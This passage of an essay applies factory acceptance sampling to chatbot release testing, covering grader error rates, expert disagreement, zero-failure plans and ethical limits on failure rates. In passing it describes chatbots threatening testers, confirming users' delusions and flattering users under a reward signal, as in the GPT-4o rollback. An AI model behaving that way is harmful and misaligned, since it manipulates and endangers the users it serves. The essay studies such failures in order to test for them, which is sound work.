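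When failures are rare, π² is tiny, so uncertainty about sensitivity adds almost nothing to the standard error. But with 10,000 good sessions in the calibration set, uncertainty about specificity alone gives a standard error of 0.035 percentage points, three and a half times the failure rate. If people labelled 10,000 random sessions without using the grader, the standard error would be only 0.01 points. Lee and colleagues found that model graders offer the greatest advantage when the true rate is near 50%, far above the rate here.

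Real calibration sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a GPT-5.4 grader that judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The grader correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. That may be precise enough for counting something common, but it is far too imprecise for measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

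Even if the lab knew the grader's error rates exactly, it would need a very large sample to show that failures are rare enough. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They convert the limit into the share of sessions that the grader would flag. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, our grader would flag 0.109% of sessions from a model exactly at the limit and 0.1% from a model that never failed. The lab would need about 800,000 graded sessions to have an 80% chance of passing the model that never failed and a 5% chance of passing the one at the limit. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

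### Human review and missed failures

It is much cheaper to have people check the flags. In 30,000 sessions, the grader would flag about 33. Of these, about 30 would be false alarms and 2.7, on average, would be real. Reviewers can read 33 sessions in a day or two, and if they judge correctly, they remove all the false alarms. The lab no longer needs a precise estimate of the specificity, and the correction becomes simple:

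π = confirmed failures ÷ (sessions graded × Se)

A lab could also make the grader stricter about what it flags. Moore and colleagues' grader scored how well each message matched a category from 0 to 10, and for categories concerning harm they counted only scores of 9 or more. People then confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 in another rare category. Both rates are far above 8%, but the logs came from people who had reported psychological harm, so such messages were probably more common than in ordinary use. With a higher cutoff, the grader also misses more failures.

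Reviewers cannot correct those misses because they never see the sessions the grader passed. In the example, the grader misses only 1 failure in 10, but some graders do much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model grader for AI agents that carried out transactions in a live product. The grader caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. A flag rate of zero from such a grader is almost no evidence of how common the defects are.

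If a grader caught 20% of severe failures (a sensitivity of 20%), a model that failed severely in 1 session in 10,000 would have about a 55% chance of getting through 30,000 sessions without a confirmed failure. With a sensitivity of 90%, the chance would be about 7%. To make up for the missed failures, the lab must divide the sample size it would need with a perfect grader by the sensitivity. For a 95% chance of at least one confirmed failure, it would need about 33,000 sessions with the better grader and 150,000 with the worse one.

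The grader's sensitivity must be measured in the same unit as the failure count. *Catching One in Five* cautions that its 20% is the share of defect patterns caught, while the correction requires the share of bad turns caught. A lab that counts failed sessions needs the share of those sessions that its grader flags.

The lab can measure how often the grader misses failures by giving it sessions that people have already identified as failures, collected from earlier models or written by staff. Reading random passed sessions is a poor way to measure this because, in the example, only about 1 in 100,000 is a failure, so reviewers would have to read 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid even if the calibration set contains a much higher share of failures than real use does, as long as the grader is equally likely to recognise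 a failure in both settings.

A modest number of known failures is enough for a useful estimate. The GPT-5.4 grader correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs, so its sensitivity is plausibly between about 77% and 93%. A failure rate corrected for sensitivity would vary by only about a fifth across that range.

But failures written for a test may be too obvious. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that a model grader separated curated high-risk and low-risk conversations almost perfectly. On individual turns of simulated conversations, the grader's scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with clinicians' ratings. The two tests measured different things, but good results on clear cases are weak evidence about borderline ones.

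A new model may also fail in ways that the grader has not seen. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when researchers reuse one model's calibration data for another. Fiedler measured a grader's accuracy as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Reusing calibration data could even make the worse model appear better, with apparently high confidence. When a lab measures a grader's sensitivity, it should therefore include some of the new model's failures, perhaps found by experts trying to provoke them.

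Fiedler recommends reporting this combined score, but when failures are rare, the lab should publish both error rates. The grader in the example scores 0.899. A grader with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 90% would get the same score but flag about 3,000 of the 30,000 sessions instead of 33.

### When experts disagree

The calculations so far assume that human reviewers are right. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental health situations. These experts agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Experts who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

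Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found even less agreement. Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 replies from four models. Their consistency ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they explained their ratings with different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another put more weight on keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Averaging such ratings does not settle who is right.

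Other studies are more encouraging. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians and model graders who used a shared rubric usually reached the same conclusions. *SAFE-Teen* reports that raters reached a clear majority more often when they scored one criterion at a time, although its clinicians still found clinical safety "quite subjective". Jafari's psychiatrists also had a shared rubric, so a rubric is not enough by itself. Asking about specific acts probably helps, because reviewers should find it easier to agree on whether a chatbot told a user that the neighbours were spying on them than on whether its reply was therapeutic.

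Even so, disputes could easily outnumber real failures. If two reviewers disagreed about a quarter of the 33 flagged sessions, they would dispute about eight, when only about three are likely to be severe failures. There may be fewer disputes than that, because many false alarms will be obvious. The lab can handle disputes by keeping two counts, one of sessions that every reviewer calls a severe failure and one of sessions that any reviewer does. If the model passes on the broader count, the disagreements don't affect the decision. If it passes only on the narrower one, the result depends on whose judgment the lab accepts, which the lab should decide before testing.

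## How does acceptance sampling decide whether a batch may ship?

Once a lab has defined severe failure and can count failures reasonably well, it needs a rule for deciding from the count whether to release the chatbot. In acceptance sampling, which factories have used for about a century, an inspector checks a sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the number of defective items in the sample is no higher than a limit fixed beforehand.

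### From telephone parts to military standards

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the method at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the US telephone system. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) described it as a "definite barrier" to defective material that kept the cost of inspection as low as possible. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) dated the method's central ideas to 1924 and provided tables that inspectors could use to choose a suitable plan.

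The Second World War spread the method. *Test Product for Acceptability*, part of a statistics handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses bullets as an example. Testing a bullet destroys it, so an army can't test them all, but if it tests none, duds may fail in battle. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a single military standard, MIL-STD-105A, combined Army and Navy tables with research from Columbia University in 1950. The 1963 edition, MIL-STD-105D, became the American civilian standard ANSI Z1.4 in 1971 and, with minor changes, the international standard ISO 2859 in 1974.

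The Department of Defense's definitions of critical, major and minor defects come from the last edition, MIL-STD-105E of 1989. The department cancelled it in 1995, but civilian versions are still published, including ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of the main part of ISO 2859.

A lab with a new chatbot is in much the same position as the army with its bullets. It cannot inspect the sessions that users will have after release, because they haven't happened yet.

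### The plan and its curve

A single sampling plan consists of two numbers. The sample size, n, is how many items the inspector examines, and the acceptance number, c, is the most defective items the sample can contain for the batch to pass. If n = 52 and c = 3, the inspector examines 52 items, accepts the batch if three or fewer are defective, and otherwise rejects it.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the probability of acceptance when the batch is much larger than the sample. If a fraction p of all items is defective, then:

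P(accept) = the sum, for d = 0 to c, of [n! ÷ (d! (n − d)!)] × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

Here d is the number of defective items in the sample. The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence of d defective and n − d good items. The part in square brackets is the number of such sequences. Adding the results for every d up to c covers all the samples that lead to acceptance.

With the 52-item plan, a batch with 2% defective items has a 98% chance of passing. The chance falls to about 50% at 7% defective and about 11% at 12% defective. A plot of these chances against the true defect rate is the plan's operating characteristic curve. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the highest tolerable defect rate, then drop straight to zero. A real curve slopes because a sample's defect rate can be higher or lower than its batch's. Larger samples make the slope steeper.

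To design a plan, the inspector picks two points on the curve:

- **Acceptable quality level (AQL):** a defect rate good enough that the plan should nearly always accept the batch. The probability of rejecting a batch at this rate is the producer's risk.
- **Lot tolerance (LTPD, for "lot tolerance percent defective"):** a defect rate bad enough that the plan should nearly always reject the batch. The probability of accepting a batch at this rate is the consumer's risk.

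Both risks are typically set between 1% and 20%, according to NIST. Dodge and Romig built their tables on a consumer's risk of 10%.

These four numbers determine the plan. A short program can find n and c, which no simple formula gives directly. It starts with c = 0, finds the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit, and checks the producer's risk. If that is too high, it tries c = 1, and so on.

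For a chatbot, each item is a session, and a defective item is a session that fails severely. In this example, the lot tolerance is 1 failure in 10,000 sessions, the consumer's risk is 5% and the AQL is 1 in 100,000. These values are illustrative, because how rare severe failures must be depends on how much harm they do. For now, we assume that the sessions are a random sample of real use and that graders catch every failure.

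### Zero failures and the rule of three

The simplest choice is a zero-failure plan, in which c = 0 and a single severe failure rejects the model. Such a plan accepts only if all n sessions are free of severe failures, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At the lot tolerance this must be no more than 5%:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 = 29,956 sessions, rounded up

The same calculation gives a shortcut for reading any test without failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore:

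p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, a lab that sees no failures in n sessions can rule out failure rates above about 3 in n, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. If the consumer's risk is 10% instead of 5%, the 3 becomes 2.3, and if it is 1%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

By this rule, a test of 1,000 sessions with no severe failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 333, with 95% confidence. A model that failed severely in 1 session in 1,000 would pass the test with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A model at the lot tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would pass 90% of the time. A lab that releases a model because it passed this test has in effect chosen a lot tolerance of 1 in 333 at a consumer's risk of 5%.

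The 5% is how often the test would pass a model exactly at the limit. It does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being better than the limit, because the share of releases that are bad also depends on the share of candidates that are bad. Suppose that of 100 candidates, 50 are bad (at the lot tolerance) and 50 are good (at the AQL). The zero-failure plan would pass about 2.5 of the bad ones and 37 of the good ones, so about 6% of the releases would be bad. If 90 of the 100 were bad, it would pass about 4.5 bad models and 7.4 good ones, and nearly 40% of the releases would be bad. A lab that chooses candidates for their popularity with users, as OpenAI did in April 2025, could put forward an unusually large share of bad ones.

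### Why allow any failures?

The zero-failure plan rejects many good models. A model at the AQL, where the failure rate is one-tenth of the lot tolerance, has only a 74% chance of getting through 29,956 sessions without a failure, so the producer's risk is 26%. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 580,000, almost 60 times lower than the lot tolerance.

A larger sample with a higher acceptance number separates good models from bad ones more reliably. Each of these plans has a consumer's risk of about 5%:

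| Acceptance number (c) | Sessions needed (n) | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 26% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 0.8% |

If the lab allows up to two failures in the sample (c = 2), it inspects about twice as many sessions as it would if it allowed none, and it cuts the risk of rejecting a good model to a tenth. If its graders catch only 90% of failures, it needs about 70,000 sessions instead of 63,000.

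Both plans give the same protection at the lot tolerance, but their curves differ elsewhere:

| True rate of severe failure | Chance of passing, c = 0 | Chance of passing, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 97% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 87% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The larger plan is more likely to pass models that are better than the lot tolerance and less likely to pass those that are worse. Neither plan guarantees much for models between the AQL and the lot tolerance. A model that fails in 1 session in 20,000 has five times the failure rate set by the AQL, yet it passes the larger plan about two times in five. If a lab finds that unacceptable, it has set its lot tolerance too high.

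Dodge and Romig found the same pattern in an example with batches of 1,000 pieces, a lot tolerance of 3% and a normal defect rate of 0.45%. With c = 0, a sample of 75 pieces gave the required protection but rejected 28.7% of normal batches. With c = 2, the sample grew to 170 and the rejections fell to 4.2%. Inspectors had to check every remaining piece in a rejected batch, so the plan with the smaller sample required more inspection overall, an average of 340 pieces per batch compared with 205. A lab has no remaining pieces to check, but a false alarm still wastes time because engineers must look for a fault in a model that was good enough to release.

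Zero-failure plans are still popular, partly because they sound strict. In 2018 the aerospace industry adopted AS9138, a standard based on them, whose stated aim was to shift attention from the producer's risk to the consumer's. Chirico (2018), in *The Paradox of Acceptance Sampling*, objected that MIL-STD-105 gave consumers better protection at the lot tolerance than most of the plans in the new standard. The arithmetic supports the general objection, because a plan with c = 2 can match the protection of any zero-failure plan. An acceptance number of zero protects consumers only if the sample is large enough, as the test of 1,000 sessions shows.

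A more serious reason to hesitate over c = 2 is that a lab following the plan could release a chatbot after watching it threaten two testers. A manufacturer whose batch passes can throw away the defective items that the inspector found, and in 1963 the Department of Defense reserved the right to reject such items even when it accepted the batch. A lab can't remove the fault by discarding the two bad sessions, because whatever made the model threaten those testers will still be there after release. If the lab retrains the model to remove the fault, it will have a new model that the 63,000 sessions didn't test.

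Still, a model that passes with no failures is not necessarily safer than one that passes with two. Two failures in 63,000 sessions suggest a rate of about 1 in 31,500, but a model with that rate would pass the zero-failure plan nearly 40% of the time, and the lab would release it without having seen how it fails. A sensible compromise is to use c = 2 but investigate every failure, and to hold the model back if any reveals a serious fault. Using judgment to reject a model that has passed raises the producer's risk but can't raise the consumer's.

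A lab raises the consumer's risk if it attributes a failed test to bad luck and runs the test again with fresh sessions. Under the zero-failure plan, a model whose failure rate equals the lot tolerance then has two chances to pass, and the consumer's risk rises from 5% to almost 10%. With up to five attempts, it reaches 23%. The Department of Defense allowed suppliers to resubmit a rejected batch only after they had re-examined every item and removed or corrected the defects. The equivalent for a lab is to find and fix the cause before testing again, and to count all earlier attempts when reporting the result.

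### Whose risk does the plan limit?

A plan built around the AQL alone mainly protects the producer. If a lab specifies only that a model at the AQL should pass 95% of the time, a zero-failure test of 5,129 sessions meets the requirement exactly. But a model at the lot tolerance would also pass that test about 60% of the time. The lab could lower its risk of rejection further by testing fewer sessions, and a test of ten sessions would almost never reject either model.

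A plan built around the lot tolerance protects the consumer because it fixes the chance that a bad batch passes. But if nobody checks the producer's risk, the plan may reject a large share of good batches, as the 29,956-session test does.

MIL-STD-105 and its descendants start from the AQL and protect the consumer by tightening inspection when quality slips. They are mainly for a long series of batches from one supplier. Under the Department of Defense's 1989 rules, inspectors switched to a stricter plan when two batches failed within a run of five or fewer, and returned to the normal plan after five in a row had passed. If five batches failed under the stricter plan, sampling stopped until the supplier had corrected the problem. ISO describes the purpose as putting "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to keep quality at least as good as the AQL.

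That pressure might work for a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks. Two rejected updates in a row would be a good reason to test the next one more strictly. But the protection builds up over a series of updates, so people who use the first bad one get little of it. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, a single bad release can do a great deal of harm before the rules tighten.

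For an isolated batch, the Department of Defense recommended choosing a limiting quality (another name for the lot tolerance) and a consumer's risk. It called risks of 5% and 10% common. *Sampling Plans with Low Consumers' Risk* likewise notes that most sampling focuses on the AQL, and recommends plans based on the limiting quality for isolated batches and for defects severe enough to need extra care. A major chatbot release fits both descriptions. The lab should therefore set the lot tolerance and consumer's risk first, then enlarge the sample until the producer's risk is acceptable.

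The AQL in the chatbot example is 0.001%, but the tables in MIL-STD-105E cover only AQLs of 0.01% or higher. The chatbot's developer will have to calculate the plan itself with the binomial formula, which has no such limit.

The army set the terms on which it bought ammunition, and NIST assumes that the producer and the consumer agree on the AQL. A chatbot's users make no such agreement with the lab. The lab is both producer and inspector, and it chooses both risks but directly bears only the producer's risk. Users can't know how large a consumer's risk they are taking unless somebody outside the lab has a say or the lab publishes its plan.

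### How the standards treat critical defects

For critical defects, which could injure someone, the standards go beyond sampling. In the 1963 edition, the Department of Defense reserved the right to "inspect every unit submitted by the supplier for critical defects" and to reject the batch as soon as it found one. It could also sample each batch and reject it for a single critical defect, which is a zero-failure plan. The 1989 edition omits this clause, but the department's *MIL-STD-1916*, issued in 1996, normally requires a contractor to have "an automated screening or a fail safe manufacturing operation" for every critical characteristic. Sampling is used only to check that the screening works. If one critical defect appears, the contractor must stop delivering the defective units, find and correct the cause, and screen all available units.

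Civilian rules can be just as strict. US respirator regulations in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) require manufacturers to inspect every item for defects that could immediately endanger life or health. For lesser defects, they allow sampling with AQLs of 1%, 2.5% and 4%, depending on how much protection the wearer loses and whether they would notice.

Some standards also set a numerical limit on critical defects. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-0045585E (AR)* advises contractors to ensure that no more than one item in a million contains a given critical defect. By the rule of three, showing this by sampling would require testing about 3 million items without finding a defect. The specification instead considers both the manufacturing defect rate and the inspection error rate. If 1 item in 10,000 is made with the defect and inspection misses 1 defect in 100, about one item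 in a million ships with the defect.

Dodge and Romig made a similar distinction in 1941, writing that vital characteristics "may not of course be candidates for sampling inspection" where inspecting every piece was feasible. A lab can't feasibly inspect every chatbot session before release. It can screen replies as the model writes them, which resembles the automated screening in MIL-STD-1916, but a screen can miss slow manipulation just as a grader can. The lab therefore still needs a sampling test, though by the standards for ammunition and respirators, a sampling test alone is weak protection against a critical defect.

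### A model is not a batch of separate items

One objection to the comparison is that a batch contains thousands of separate items, some good and some defective, while a lab releases a single model. If the model has a fault, every copy has it, so it seems odd to ask what fraction of a model is defective.

Acceptance sampling can be applied to a chatbot by treating the model as a process that produces sessions. Statisticians distinguish between sampling a finite batch to judge those particular items and sampling a process to judge everything it will produce under the same conditions. Dodge and Romig relied on the second idea when they calculated the producer's risk for "uniform product", meaning the output of a process with a constant probability p of making a defective piece. Likewise, a randomly chosen future session of a chatbot in use has some probability of being a severe failure.

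The binomial formula applies to a random sample of sessions even if all the failures come from one fault. Suppose that 1 user session in 2,000 involves a belief that the neighbours are spying, and that the model confirms the belief in one-fifth of those sessions. Then 1 session in 10,000 is a severe failure, and the formula needs only that rate. It also fits chatbots better than factory goods, because it assumes that the batch is far larger than the sample. A popular chatbot may hold billions of sessions, compared with 63,000 in the test.

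The failure rate depends on the model and on its users, system prompt, memory and any limit on chat length. When Microsoft raised Bing's limit from 5 turns to 20, a test of 5-turn sessions would have been little help in estimating the failure rate under the new limit. If a news story made fear of surveillance twice as common, the failure rate in the example above would double without any change to the model.

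In its sampling standard, the Department of Defense wanted each batch to contain only one type of item, made under essentially the same conditions, as far as practicable. ISO applies its plans separately to each production process. A lab that puts the same model into a coding tool and a companion app should likewise test the two products separately. If it pooled them and most of the sampled sessions were coding, where Sharma and colleagues found little distortion, it could approve a model that would fail badly as a companion.

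A shared cause also makes failures easier to investigate. An engineer can learn little from one defective fuse about which others are defective, but a lab can replay a failed session from its transcript and vary the wording to find out what triggers the failure. These extra sessions don't belong in the count because they aren't a random sample. They can still show that the two failures in a passing test came from a common kind of question, which would be a good reason to delay the release.

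### Deming's criticism

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after World War II, argued that inspection does not create quality, because the factory has already made a defect by the time an inspector finds it. He urged managers to stop depending on mass inspection and to improve the process until inspection was mostly unnecessary.

Deming also had a more technical objection to sampling. If a process is stable and its defect rate is known, each item is like the toss of a coin with known odds, so finding three defects in a sample provides no information about the rest of the batch. Accepting some batches and rejecting others is then pointless, because their uninspected items are equally good on average. Deming concluded that the manufacturer should inspect either every item or none, depending on the costs. If inspecting an item costs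 $1 and letting a defect through costs $1,000, the manufacturer should inspect every item when more than 1 in 1,000 is defective, and none otherwise.

The technical complaint does not invalidate a test of a new model, because the lab doesn't know the model's failure rate. Each sampled session is evidence about that rate, and so about every session after release. The complaint would be stronger if the lab kept repeating the test on an unchanged model whose failure rate it already knew well.

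The broader criticism, that rejecting a bad model doesn't give a lab a good one to replace it, is harder to answer. A good sampling test might have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but it would not have changed the reward signal that encouraged the flattery, and OpenAI's rollback restored a version with the same fault.

In 1942, as NIST records, Dodge described the purpose of acceptance sampling as protecting the consumer and also "encouraging the producer in the use of process quality control". Having to inspect every piece of a rejected batch gave Bell's suppliers and workshops a strong reason to make fewer defects. A lab has a similar incentive only if a failed test delays the release. If managers can overrule the result, or rerun the test until the model passes, engineers have less reason to fix the training.

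The US military eventually accepted part of Deming's case. The Department of Defense prohibited fixed AQLs and lot tolerances as firm requirements in its specifications, arguing that they "imply that defects are allowable" and give contractors no reason to improve. A lab might likewise prefer not to announce that it tolerates its chatbot threatening a user in one of every 10,000 sessions. But the department also acknowledged that these figures describe the risk a customer is willing to take. That risk remains if a contract leaves them out, just as a lab that refuses to name a tolerable failure rate will still release models that sometimes fail.

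Given Deming's criticism, a lab can still use the sampling test to check its work, but not to replace that work. A manufacturer with years of data on a stable process may be able to skip the test, but a lab that has just changed its reward signals, training data and model's memory has no such record.

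## How rare must severe failures be before release is acceptable?

The limit of 1 severe failure in 10,000 sessions was an example. A sampling plan can test a strict limit or a lax one equally well, so somebody has to choose the limit on other grounds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that most regulators in other industries copy limits from elsewhere. Some look instead at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and a few weigh costs against benefits. A chatbot that threatens or manipulates its users has no close counterpart whose limit could be copied.

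### Counting the people harmed

One approach is to multiply the failure rate by the number of sessions and ask whether the result is tolerable. For a chatbot with 100 million sessions a day:

| Limit on severe failures | Failures allowed per day | Yearly risk to a user with ten sessions a week | Clean test sessions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 300,000 |
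| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 0.05% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 30 million |

The last column uses the rule of three. The strictest limit allows only ten failures a day, but testing for it takes 30 million sessions. A model grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them, and people would have to check every flagged session.

A limit on the total number of failures per day is not enough. A small chatbot with 1 million sessions a day could fail in 1 session in 100,000 and produce only ten failures a day, but each of its users would run 100 times the risk in the bottom row. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators often set one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill several people at once. A chatbot's failures happen separately, but a single release decision can cause thousands of them, so a lab has reason to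 limit both the risk to each user and the total number of failures.

Many regulators use a limit of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death. To apply it to a chatbot, a lab would need to know how often a severe failure leads to a death. If 1 in 1,000 severe failures did (an invented figure), a user with ten sessions a week would be within the limit only if fewer than about 1 session in 520,000 failed severely. Nobody knows the real share, and a limit based on deaths doesn't cover any other kind of harm.

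### Weighing benefits against losses

Counting failures leaves out what the other sessions are worth. A cost-benefit rule takes both into account. If b is the average benefit of a session and L is the average loss from a severe failure, releasing the model does more good than harm when its failure rate p is low enough that:

p < b ÷ L

Suppose, for illustration, that a session is worth 10 cents to the user and a severe failure costs the user $10,000 in treatment, lost work and distress. Benefits and losses are then equal when 1 in 100,000 sessions fails severely ($0.10 ÷ $10,000). At 100 million sessions a day, the benefits would be worth $10 million and the 1,000 failures would cost $10 million. If the average loss were $100,000 instead, the break-even rate would be 1 in 1 million.

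Uhlig, Colson and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions*, build an entire sampling plan on this idea. They define the utility of accepting a batch as:

N × B − X × D − n × T

N is the number of items in the batch, B the benefit of each, X the number of defective items, D the damage each of those does, n the number of items tested and T the cost of each test. Rejecting the batch avoids the damage but loses the benefit, leaving only the testing cost, −n × T. The inspector also states a belief about the likely defect rate, usually based on earlier batches. A computer can then compare sample sizes and acceptance numbers by their expected utility.

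In one example, a customs officer inspects a shipment of 10,000 packages of meat. A bad package does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, so the break-even defect rate is 1%. The officer recently tested 20 packages from the same supplier and found no defects. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected defect rate is then about 2.4%, which is too high to accept the shipment untested. The officer therefore plans to test 65 packages and accept the shipment only if none are defective. If all 65 are good, the expected rate falls to about 0.6%, below break-even. If one is bad, the expected rate is about 1.7%, still above break-even.

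A plan of this kind limits the expected loss but not the consumer's risk. A shipment with 2% bad packages, twice the break-even rate, would still pass about 27% of the time. The plan also depends heavily on the inspector's initial belief. Uhlig and colleagues warn that a slightly more optimistic belief often produces a plan with no testing. They guard against this by giving 20% of the weight to a belief that assumes no knowledge of the supplier. In *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024), the same group lets the producer and the consumer start from different beliefs. That would suit chatbots, since a lab is likely to be more confident in its model than its users have reason to be.

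The limit also depends on whose losses count. In the meat example, the officer counts the cost of illness to society, while a retailer might count only lost sales, fines and recalls. If a lab earned 1 cent per session and lost $20 through lawsuits and damage to its reputation for each severe failure (again, invented figures), its break-even rate would be 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the limit based on users' benefits and losses.

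### Can many small benefits outweigh grave harm?

Even if the figures are right, the comparison is open to a moral objection, because nobody gains nearly as much as the harmed user loses. At the break-even rate in the example, 100,000 sessions each bring someone 10 cents of benefit, and one of them does $10,000 of harm.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known case of this kind in 1998. In Politika's version, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room for a World Cup match that millions are watching live. Jones is suffering electric shocks, and a rescue would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones, however many people are watching.

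The reason comes from his theory, contractualism, under which an act is wrong if any individual could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Jones can object to the pain, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match. Viewers cannot add their complaints together, because no viewer suffers the total. By the same reasoning, a lab could not justify a user's psychotic episode by pointing to 100,000 slightly better emails.

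A complete ban on adding has strange consequences, however. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. If numbers never count, the lifeguard could just as reasonably toss a coin. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier reasoning about such cases "mistaken in several respects" and accepts that the lifeguard should save the larger group. But the swimmers all have equally strong claims, so his change of view does not show that millions of viewers with weaker claims can outweigh Jones.

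Many philosophers take a position in between, called limited or partial aggregation. As the philosopher Tomi Francis defines it, many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh one serious harm, but no number of trivial harms can. Critics doubt that this position is consistent. Suppose enough lost hands outweigh a death, enough broken fingers outweigh a lost hand, and so on in small steps down to headaches. It seems to follow that enough headaches outweigh a death, which the position denies.

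Liao reports that Patrick Tomlin and Alastair Norcross have argued that limited aggregation breaks this and other principles of rational choice. Liao replies by separating claims with a fixed threshold instead of comparing them pair by pair. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* answers another critic, Horton, and concludes that some versions of limited aggregation survive, though fewer than before. The dispute is not settled, but a lab can accept, without a complete theory, that a saved minute and a psychotic episode are not comparably serious.

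If limited aggregation is right, a lab should leave trivial benefits out of b when the loss is grave. It could still count sessions that prevented comparably grave harm, such as one in which the chatbot persuaded a user with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance. The lab would then have to estimate how many grave harms its chatbot prevents, which may be even harder than counting those it causes.

Defenders of the cost-benefit rule can reply that a release differs from the Jones case because nobody knows in advance who will suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until one kills him in an accident that is nobody's fault. Bob would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive, but before the accident he had good reason to accept a tiny risk in return for large benefits. Those benefits and risks all fall within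 one life, so the argument doesn't add them up across different people. Most contractualists, including Scanlon, now give at least some weight to this forward-looking view.

Francis objects that this view gives too much priority to victims we can identify over those who are only statistics, which could lead a lab to take its future victims too lightly. But many people feel that identifying the victim makes a difference. They would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for each pedestrian killed, but would still let a driver brake for a pedestrian in the road. By the same reasoning, a failure limit might justify releasing a chatbot, but it would not justify ignoring a particular user the lab knew to be in danger.

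Some regulators limit the role of cost-benefit analysis without abandoning it. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1 million as broadly acceptable. Operators must usually reduce any risk between these limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A lab could likewise set a failure rate that no amount of convenience can justify, and a lower rate that it must keep working towards.

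### Separate limits for vulnerable users

The comparison with driving justifies accepting rare severe failures only if the people who bear the risk also get enough of the benefit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an Amish farmer who gets nothing from air travel dies when debris from a plane falls on him. A user prone to delusions may benefit from a chatbot but could face a much higher risk than other users.

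Suppose that 3% of sessions come from vulnerable users and that the model fails severely in 1 in 1,000 of them. In the other 97%, it fails 1 time in 1 million. The overall rate is:

0.03 × 0.001 + 0.97 × 0.000001 = 0.000031

That is about 3 in 100,000, well below a limit of 1 in 10,000. This model would pass the 63,000-session plan, which allows two failures, about 69% of the time. Yet vulnerable users would suffer 97% of the failures, and a vulnerable user with ten sessions a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one severe failure in a year. With the invented figures from the cost-benefit example, each of that user's sessions would bring 10 cents of benefit and an expected loss of $10.

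A separate limit for vulnerable users would prevent this. To show that the failure rate for these users is below 1 in 10,000, the lab needs about 30,000 sessions from that group without a failure, in addition to the general test. The lab could detect the problem with the model in the example much sooner, since 3,000 sessions from vulnerable users would have a 95% chance of containing a failure.

Finding enough sessions from vulnerable users may take more work than inspecting them. If the lab drew from ordinary traffic, it would have to sort through about 1 million sessions to find 30,000. It would also need a way to recognise vulnerable users, which raises privacy problems because the signs often concern their health. If only half the selected sessions came from vulnerable users, and the rest almost never failed, the failure rate in the sample would be about half the group's true rate. The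 lab would then need to select 60,000 sessions to include 30,000 from vulnerable users.

A lab could use the subject of a conversation as a less intrusive guide. Sharma and colleagues found far more distortion in conversations about relationships than in those about software, so a lab could at least set a separate limit on severe failures in personal conversations. This would miss vulnerable users who were asking about something else.

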